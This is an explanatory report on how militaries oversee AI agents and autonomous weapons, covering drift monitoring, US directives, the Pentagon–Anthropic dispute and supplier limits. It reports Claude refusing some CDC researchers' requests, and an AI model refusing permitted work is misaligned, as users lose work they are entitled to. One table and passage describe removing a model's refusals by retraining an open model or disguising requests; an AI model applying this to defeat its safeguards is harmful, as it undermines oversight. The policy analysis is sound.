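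One method is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was at certification. Engineers feed this copy a sample of inputs from real missions and compare its choices with those of the agent in service. If the copy asks for approval where the agent in service did not, the agent's behaviour has changed. The copy is kept fixed because monitoring software that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour may miss a slow decline.

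The paper also proposes setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming an owner for the remaining uncertainty. Evidence might lapse when a developer replaces the model, a new subagent joins or the agent's behaviour moves outside its declared range. Aviation and nuclear power offer precedents for renewed approval. American rules for medical devices let a manufacturer agree on a limited set of future changes in advance.

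It is unknown how much change should trigger a new test, and Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue. Expiry could also require a lot of testing. If a developer updated the agent every two weeks and each update required 300 new runs, the army would need 7,800 runs a year. It would also need a rule for the time between expiry and the next test, such as restricting the agent to reconnaissance, because the expiry date would have no practical effect if units could go on using the agent as before.

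*Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that US Army staff check some AI agents' work daily, retrain them where necessary and gradually let them do more. The command's general says a human is in the loop for all current work. The procedure is sensible, but the article gives no error rates to show how well it works, and these agents operate on computer networks and direct no robots.

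The Pentagon may lack the staff to do such testing widely. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department. That is 126 for each person in the office, though the ratio exaggerates the shortage because project teams do their own testing. Still, KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials surveyed had identified risks in using their project in operations.

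### Nobody has tested the supervisor

Richard and colleagues identify supervision as the largest gap but do not assess how to close it. Assessing this would require experiments with human operators, which their collection of practices does not cover, and a stable baseline for the agent, because nobody can judge whether an operator trusts an agent too much without knowing how reliable it is. Until there are criteria for good supervision, they write, the promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present, not on evidence that the operator exercises oversight.

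The case for several operational limits is therefore incomplete. Firing approval and abort commands work only if the person notices that something is wrong. The calculation for the road junction depends on the assumption that the operator recognises nine out of ten false matches, and an army would have to measure how many its own operators recognise.

Testers could plant false targets in exercises and count how many the operators reject. If the operators caught all 30 of 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, by the rule of three at 95 percent confidence. The exercise would also have to reproduce the workload and the long, dull hours of a real mission. Operators may become less careful over time, so this evidence would need an expiry date.

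### Weapons with incomplete evidence

Armies have always used weapons before anyone knew everything about them, and waiting can also lead to deaths. New soldiers go to war without a measured error rate. KJZZ reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth made a related argument in January 2026, saying the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people intend.

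MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter from Owen West and Max Strasiser, who are helping to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command. They wrote that the Pentagon will use performance in competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. This approach has considerable merit because an opponent in an exercise may find failures that a scripted test would miss.

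Past tests are a less reliable guide to how an agent will behave than to how an older weapon will. A shell changes little in storage, so the first 300 test firings are a good guide to the next firing, but an agent that keeps a memory may have changed since its last test. Soldiers change too, but they don't all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas copies of one model might.

An agent's failures can also be harder to see than a shell that does not explode, because a commander may not notice that a report is missing. The agent's performance in combat would then look better than it was, since the record would include the targets the agent found but not the warnings it discarded.

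Armies will never have complete evidence and do not have to wait for it, but the gaps affect where they can reasonably learn by experience. An interceptor over the open sea, where the crew can see each miss on radar, is much better suited to this than an agent that decides which reports reach the commander.

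## National rules for autonomous weapons

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 has a few senior Pentagon officials decide whether to put most autonomous weapons into service. Evidence about a new weapon is never complete, so they must judge whether it is good enough. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Garamone (2023) wrote in a Pentagon news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core had not changed.

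On 5 June 2026, President Trump set a 90-day deadline for another update to the directive. The deadline expired on 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, and there is no reliable account of what an updated one says. Vincent does not mention an update in a report of 2 December on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with a new targeting doctrine in April.

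### Two reviews by senior officials

If a company offered the Pentagon a loitering munition that attacks any air-defence radar that switches on, the Department of Defense directive would require senior officials to approve it twice, because the munition finds its own targets after launch. According to Tan, the Israeli Harpy drone could attack radars in this way from the early 1990s.

The first approval is required before *formal development*, which in most programmes begins after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design, so early research needs no approval. Three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer.

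The second approval comes before *fielding*, when the weapon becomes available for operational use. For this approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but sending a prototype on real operations does. A company that won its contract through a prize contest would therefore still need this approval for an autonomous weapon.

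The officials have to verify seven points each time:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Equipment, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to what the commander intends, or else stops or asks the operator | – |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | – |
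| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less serious | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions, and engineers can correct the software quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The legal review is complete |
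| Training | – | Operators and commanders learn what the weapon can and cannot do |
| Controls | – | Trained operators can understand them and switch functions on and off |

The second row matters most for the radar-hunting munition. If the commander wants it to search one valley for an hour, it must finish its attacks within that time and place. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive thus requires limits on time and area but lets the commander choose them, so a limit of either an hour or a week could comply.

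The directive sets no maximum failure rate either. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the glossary defines making failures less likely as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It would be hard to set one number for both a ship's gun and a munition over a town, but without a number, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers would accept 300 clean test runs or require 30,000. The directive assigns the research under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds, which may exist in other documents.

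As the row on AI principles shows, approval requires a commitment to responsible AI. This requirement has more force than the non-binding memo that the Government Accountability Office examined, but there must still be people who can check that it is met. According to KJZZ, the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the vacancies in its responsible-AI office.

### What the directive permits

None of these steps bans any kind of weapon. When the Pentagon revised the directive, the responsible official said it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). The officials could approve a drone that searches for and attacks enemy soldiers if it passed its legal review, whereas the ICRC would ban such a weapon outright.

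An approval procedure has some advantages over a ban, since reviewers can reject a dangerous design that no treaty mentions and accept a useful one under strict conditions. But the outcome depends on who holds the offices. If three new officials are willing to accept more risk, they can approve weapons that their predecessors would have refused, without any change to the written rules.

The public also knows very little about how the procedure works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the directive came into force, that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The Pentagon has since said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, or whether companies avoid it by designing weapons that do not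 need it.

### Four exemptions and a waiver

They have several ways to do that, because the directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, if nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target only objects;
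- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as a jammer.

The exemptions remove only the senior review. The weapons still need tests and a legal review, and they must allow appropriate human judgement.

The second exemption would cover a ship's automatic gun while its crew supervises it, and also an interceptor that protects an air base from drones. The same interceptor would need the full review if the army sent it over the front to hunt for drones, because it would no longer be defending a base or a vehicle. An automatic gun that shoots at people would need the review even if it only guarded a base, because both defensive exemptions cover only weapons that target objects.

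The first exemption depends on intention, so one drone can be exempt while an identical one is not. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets and could plausibly count as autonomous. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator had to make the final decision on each attack. A drone operated that way is semi-autonomous. A commander needs senior approval before letting it attack without that decision, but there may be nothing in the drone itself to prevent the change.

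The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. Human Rights Watch considers this a significant loophole. Under a waiver, the military must still test the weapon and review its legality, but senior officials no longer have to consider all the evidence together. The military would most want to use the waiver during a war. A provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, would require the defense secretary to tell the defence committees in Congress about each waiver within 30 days. The notice would cover the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, though part of it could be classified.

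### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive governs which weapons the Pentagon develops and fields. A separate publication, the joint targeting doctrine, sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new version is not classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg's reporters read the new version, and NDTV republished their account.

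A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", by which it means that a person initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine is more cautious in other passages. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of armed conflict. It also says that AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

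A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. How far this conflicts with the doctrine depends on what the official meant by "always" and "critical".

If the statement only describes what the Pentagon does today, it does not conflict with the doctrine, which also describes current practice as in the loop. Even then, the statement is accurate only if the automatic guns on American warships do not count as AI, because they fire without approval of each shot.

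If "always" is a promise about the future, it can still be compatible with the doctrine for minor decisions. For example, if an orchestrator sends a scout drone to another road while an officer watches, AI has initiated an action under human monitoring, but a person still decides on any strike. If the orchestrator also orders the strike and the officer can only abort it, this still fits the doctrine's phrase but breaks the promise, because a decision to attack is critical under any sensible definition. Completely autonomous systems would break the promise even more clearly.

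The doctrine says only that such systems may become necessary, so the Pentagon has not decided to adopt them. But the directive would not prevent their adoption, because it has never required a person in the loop. The official's assurance therefore goes further than the Pentagon's published weapons policy, and a later official could withdraw it without changing that policy.

### The presidential memorandum

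The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update to the directive. It also tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but requires their AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The memorandum gives little guidance on what the new directive should contain. The directive must ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not specify whether to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines *controllability* as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A supervised weapon that attacks unless someone stops it could meet that definition. A weapon that people switch off only after its first mistake could also meet it, depending on how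 soon the corrective action has to come.

The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret. But it orders standard testing methods for AI in national security within 120 days, and plans for a test range. If the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies carry this out well, reviewers may have better evidence in the future.

After the first update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, although the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) did require the Pentagon to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years. Yearly reviews could help officials keep up with AI agents, but frequent changes could leave companies unsure which rules will apply when their weapon is finished.

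Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops by mistake. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also warned that an accident could lead an ally to restrict American bases or flights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. If the update is still unfinished, the Pentagon may also have found 90 days too short.

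CSIS proposes the more fundamental change of treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. Reviewers would then examine the scout drone, orchestrator, ranking software and missile together, including the choices that software makes before an officer sees any targets. But armies assemble kill chains for each operation. If adding a different scout drone created a new weapon system, the three officials could not review every combination. They would have to approve a type of kill chain, with limits on which parts commanders may exchange.

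### Faster approval for weapons against drones

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo shortening the Pentagon's approval process for weapons used against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete their review of such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while they complete the remaining paperwork.

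The memo does not change the rules for operating these defences, according to the Pentagon release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer republished as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. However, Directive 3000.09 already exempts a supervised interceptor from senior review if it defends a base. The memo speeds up the safety and legal reviews, which are among the few remaining checks on such an interceptor.

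There are good reasons to approve requests quickly. Unauthorised drones have appeared over American bases in growing numbers, and a base waiting months for an interceptor has no protection from them. Another service's test results can also be adequate, so repeating the tests may waste time. But rejecting a request now takes more work than approving it, because the official must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, adds that a version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". An official with doubts may therefore find it easier to approve.

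The memo also exempts equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, from extensive legal review. This makes sense for a microphone that detects propeller noise and alerts a guard. But if the microphone directs an interceptor without anyone checking, reviewers would need to assess the microphone and interceptor together, just as they would a scout drone and the artillery that receives its coordinates directly.

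### Britain and China

The British Ministry of Defence published its policy on AI in weapons in June 2022. Like the Pentagon, it has not banned autonomous weapons in general, but it rejects those that lack "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry does not think this always requires someone to watch in real time. Its example is a weapon that defends against hypersonic missiles and may have to fire faster than a person can react. People can influence such a weapon beforehand by setting its operating limits.

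The practical difference between Britain's policy and the Pentagon's may be small, although Britain's sounds stricter because it calls some systems unacceptable. Whether the radar-hunting munition would be acceptable depends on whether the ministry considers a commander's choice of area and time to be sufficient involvement. A clearer difference is that JSP 936, a separate ministry directive, has covered AI throughout British defence since 2024. Unlike the American directive, it can therefore apply to target-ranking software that is not part of a weapon system.

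China has supported a very narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva treaty talks, it called them unacceptable if they have five characteristics: they are lethal, they operate without human control for the whole mission, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. China considered other autonomous weapons acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

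If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, almost any design falls outside the ban. An off switch would exempt even a munition that searches for people, and armies have little use for a weapon they can never stop. China's condition that people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time is more demanding. Taken literally, it would exclude a munition that keeps attacking after jamming has cut its link, a weapon the American directive could allow. The paper has no rule for weapons that fall between the two categories. It is also a negotiating position, and China has not published an approval procedure as detailed as the Pentagon's, so outsiders cannot tell whether the paper influences what Chinese companies build.

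### Legal review of software that changes

Britain, China and Ukraine are all parties to the First Additional Protocol. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

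The reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. For the radar-hunting munition, they would need to know how often it mistakes civilian transmitters for military radars. They might conclude that it is lawful over the open sea but not near an airport. Even after a weapon is reviewed, commanders must still judge each attack. States review their own weapons and do not have to publish the results.

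The duty to review new weapons also covers any new "means or method of warfare", so there is a good case for reviewing an unarmed orchestrator that decides which targets to propose. States could still disagree about whether a given program is a method of warfare or ordinary office software.

A legal review of a rifle stays valid for years because the rifle hardly changes, but the munition's software may change within weeks. Suppose lawyers approve the munition in January, when it recognises three types of radar. In March, engineers add a fourth. In May, they retrain the software on new recordings without changing the list of radar types. In July, the army moves the munition from a desert to a coast with many civilian ships.

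The Pentagon's directive requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. It does not define "substantially", but the move to the coast probably meets that test, and the fourth radar might. The retraining is the hardest case, because the weapon's description stays the same while its errors may change. The directive also requires tests of later software changes to make sure they have not weakened important safety features.

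But reviewing every change would delay fixes, and under the directive, engineers should be able to correct unintended behaviour quickly. If they found that the munition mistook a ferry's radar for a military one, a long review would either leave the faulty version in use or ground the munition. Even if each review took only the 10 days that Hegseth's memo allows for counter-drone weapons, an update every two weeks would mean 260 days of legal review a year.

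AI agents make it even harder to know what the reviewers have approved. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent's memory can change its behaviour without an update. A commander can also give an agent a new kind of task in a single sentence, and lawyers cannot review every possible instruction in advance.

They could instead approve the agent with fixed limits that separate software enforces. Engineers could then improve the agent within those limits, but changing the limits would require a new review. Such software cannot guarantee accurate target recognition, so the review would have to set a maximum error rate, and the army would have to measure the agent's error rate again after each update.

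## Limits set by AI companies and robot makers

A legal review covers what an army may do with an agent, but the company that supplies the agent's language model may also forbid certain uses in its contract or train the model to refuse them. In 2026, such limits led to a public dispute and two lawsuits between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Those terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

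In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which left little room for compromise.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. He did not reject them in principle and thought they might prove critical for national defence, but he objected that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together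 on making the models more reliable.

Amodei objects to mass surveillance regardless of how reliable AI is. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He considers this incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal.

The limit on weapons applied only when software took over both critical functions, so the Pentagon could still use Claude to help propose targets for officers to approve, as it did in Maven. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 156 people, including 120 children, according to Amnesty International. He said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

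### From a deadline to a ban

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

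Anthropic did not give in, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under that rule, a firm that made boots for the Army would have had to give up its Army business or stop using Claude, even for answering customers' emails.

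Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, for reasons given in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a December meeting at which Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the red lines. Having to call a supplier during an attack would be a serious constraint, but without that offer the Pentagon would have had no exceptions at all.

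Michael's memo also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, a day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon's offices had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* on 11 September that the migration was nearly complete. By the end of that month, the Pentagon had said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. Replacing the supplier had taken about seven months, during a war with Iran. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was therefore not permanent, but a commander who had lost the software overnight would have been in a much worse position.

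### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on the risk that an "adversary" sabotages or subverts a system | A 2018 act, on the risk that "any person" sabotages or otherwise manipulates a product |
| Does the supplier have to mean harm? | Yes | No |
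| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

The difference between the laws only partly explains the results, because the judges also drew different conclusions from the same events. Claude had once refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists these refusals among the evidence that persuaded the appeals court in Washington that the Pentagon's worry was reasonable. Judge Rita Lin in California, however, noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

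The judges also disagreed about an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The majority in Washington thought it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as expected. Lin pointed out that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

Lin also found that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what users ask it. The two limits existed only in the contract. But Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington opinion, reasoned that Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model before delivery, so that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

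Both judges could be right about the technology, because a company that cannot access a model after delivery can still build a refusal into it beforehand. The Pentagon tests each new model, but a model could complete 300 test runs without refusing and still have a refusal rate of almost 1 percent. This risk is a stronger reason to test carefully and ask suppliers what they have trained a model to refuse than to treat a supplier that openly states its limits as a saboteur.

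The Washington ruling may also discourage technical safeguards. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it, whatever the motive. A supplier that wants to avoid the label now has a reason to leave such refusals out of its military models and rely on a written promise, which a user can break without the company noticing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

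Both rulings are in force. Lin's injunction still blocks the designation under Section 3252 and the related measures by other agencies, while the 2018 act lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had overturned three major rulings that had favoured the government.

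### The terms of OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's published limits look similar to Anthropic's. In principles dated 8 July 2026, the company said its Pentagon contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contracts also exclude mass domestic surveillance and "high-stakes automated decisions".

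This is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order that every AI contract must allow any lawful use. The Pentagon may have accepted from OpenAI what it would not accept from Anthropic. Or the contracts may define the banned uses by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, in which case the limit on weapons would add little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person in the loop and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In an internal memo reported in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He is a competitor and had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his opinion needs independent support. The exact wording of the contracts would settle the matter.

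Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Maven. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the department would also use xAI's Grok. Contracts under his order must permit any lawful use, so a stricter general policy on either company's website would not necessarily bind the Pentagon.

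OpenAI's role in the orchestrator prize is reportedly limited to translating commands, and Google has withdrawn. Bloomberg reported in February, citing people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were also competing. Any conditions they set are less clear than OpenAI's.

The contest also shows that OpenAI's principles can be read in two ways, depending on what "direct" means. Suppose an officer says, "Clear the valley of enemy armour," and OpenAI's model turns this into an instruction for drones that choose their own targets. On a plain reading, the model is directing autonomous weapons, even though it has not chosen a target itself. OpenAI could reply that the officer directs the drones and the model only translates, in which case the principles would permit the strike.

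### Whether a supplier should limit lawful use

Both sides agree that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Amodei called this the department's prerogative, and Lin treated it as undisputed. The two sides disagree about whether a company that wants to keep the Pentagon as a customer may exclude lawful uses.

The argument from democratic authority is that elected leaders decide how a country fights, within limits set by Congress and the courts. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. After the Washington ruling, Michael wrote that troops would sleep better knowing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". If every capable supplier set the same limit, they could in effect ban a weapon that Congress had chosen to allow.

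However, a company that refuses to supply something is not commanding troops. Anthropic did not tell anyone which targets to attack, and its limits left the Pentagon free to buy or build another model for autonomous weapons. "Lawful" can also be a weak limit, because much of what governs American autonomous weapons is policy that the Pentagon writes for itself. Officials could relax that policy without a vote in Congress and then require every supplier to go along. Where Congress has not acted, a company's refusal is one of the few outside checks on the Pentagon.

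Company limits are an unstable check, as Google's change of policy shows, and nobody elected the people who apply them. A law would be better on both counts. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. If Congress barred language models from selecting and attacking targets, the limit would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, and voters could hold someone responsible for it.

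The Pentagon also has a practical objection to depending on a supplier that could add restrictions. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If an army built its orchestrator around one model and the supplier narrowed the terms a year later, the army would have to replace the model and repeat its tests, perhaps during a war. It would be worse if the model unexpectedly refused an instruction in the middle of an attack.

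These are good reasons to demand terms that stay fixed for the length of the contract, a full list of what the model will refuse, and a backup supplier, but they do not show that the terms must allow everything. An air force can plan around a helicopter that the maker has not approved for flight in icy conditions, as long as it knows this before buying.

The helicopter also illustrates the best argument for letting the supplier set limits, that it knows its product's faults. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding how its models behave and where they fail. Buyers usually want such information, and a company that knows its model is too unreliable for a weapon has good reason not to sell it for that use. Soldiers and civilians near the target would bear the consequences of an error without having had a say in the decision.

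But Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and the Pentagon does its own tests and knows its missions better. Anthropic's limit also ignores how much the risk varies. If nobody approves the individual attacks, it excludes an interceptor over the open sea as well as a munition searching a town. The company's expertise therefore supports a warning and a refusal to take part more clearly than a permanent rule. Amodei himself would reconsider the limit if the models became reliable enough.

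On balance, a supplier should be able to exclude a use openly and in advance, but should not be able to grant or refuse permission during an operation. The government should be free to buy elsewhere, without punishing the supplier in non-military markets. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the international law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, raises the question of whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection would now be a supply chain risk too. In his June memorandum, Trump also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that act against the memorandum's policy, which puts further pressure on suppliers to agree.

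### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and look into technical features that could reduce the risk of the robots being armed. They did not object to existing technology that governments use to defend themselves.

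The pledge covers attaching weapons to robots, such as mounting a rifle on an inspection robot, but not selling robots to armies. A signatory could sell a four-legged scout that sends coordinates to an artillery unit without breaking the pledge, even if a strike depended on those coordinates. Most other systems that support weapons without carrying them also fall outside the pledge.

The pledge also binds only the companies that signed it. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, did not sign and sells to armed forces. In 2021 another company displayed a Ghost Robotics robot fitted with a rifle at an army trade show in Washington. Anduril and Scout AI develop products for military customers from the start, so a pledge about general-purpose robots has little effect on them.

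In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a four-legged robot carrying a rifle in an exercise with Cambodia. According to several news reports, it resembled a Unitree model. The resemblance does not prove that Unitree made the robot. Even if it did, Unitree may not have broken its promise, because a soldier can buy a robot from a dealer and attach a rifle without the maker's help.

### After a model or robot changes hands

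The Chinese drone maker DJI went further than the pledge and suspended its business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. Both armies kept flying its drones, which they could still buy through other countries. Refusing to sell a product can make it more expensive and harder to repair, but rarely stops an army from getting it if it is mass-produced.

An army can get an open model without a dealer, because the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. If the model refuses to plan a strike, engineers can train it further on examples of the answers they want until it mostly stops refusing. The developer cannot see this or recall the copies. OpenAI's model in the prize contest is open-source, so limiting its use to translation depends on OpenAI's partners and the Pentagon keeping to that limit.

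| Limit | What it can achieve | How a user can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Makes a banned use a breach, if anyone finds out | Use the model where the supplier cannot see it |
| Refusals in a model on the supplier's servers | Blocks some requests, and the supplier can close the account | Disguise the purpose or change supplier |
| Refusals in an open model | Deters casual misuse | Retrain the model |
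| Refusal to sell a robot | Raises the price and slows delivery | Buy from a reseller |
| Pledge not to arm a robot | Withholds the maker's help and expertise | Fit the weapon separately |
| Software lock on a robot | Stops users without the skill to remove it | Replace the control software |

A supplier has the most influence while the buyer still needs something from it, such as server access, spare parts or software updates. For instance, a robot maker could refuse to service robots that someone has armed, which would soon affect an army with thousands of them. But the Pentagon objects to this dependence, and an army that expects a dispute with its supplier can stock up on parts or switch to an open model in advance.

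## The treaty talks in Geneva

An army can avoid a supplier's limits by buying elsewhere or building its own software, but a treaty would bind it whoever made the software, provided its government joined. States have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate agreements attached to the Convention, called *protocols*, contain the rules for particular weapons. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and campaigners want a new one on autonomous weapons.

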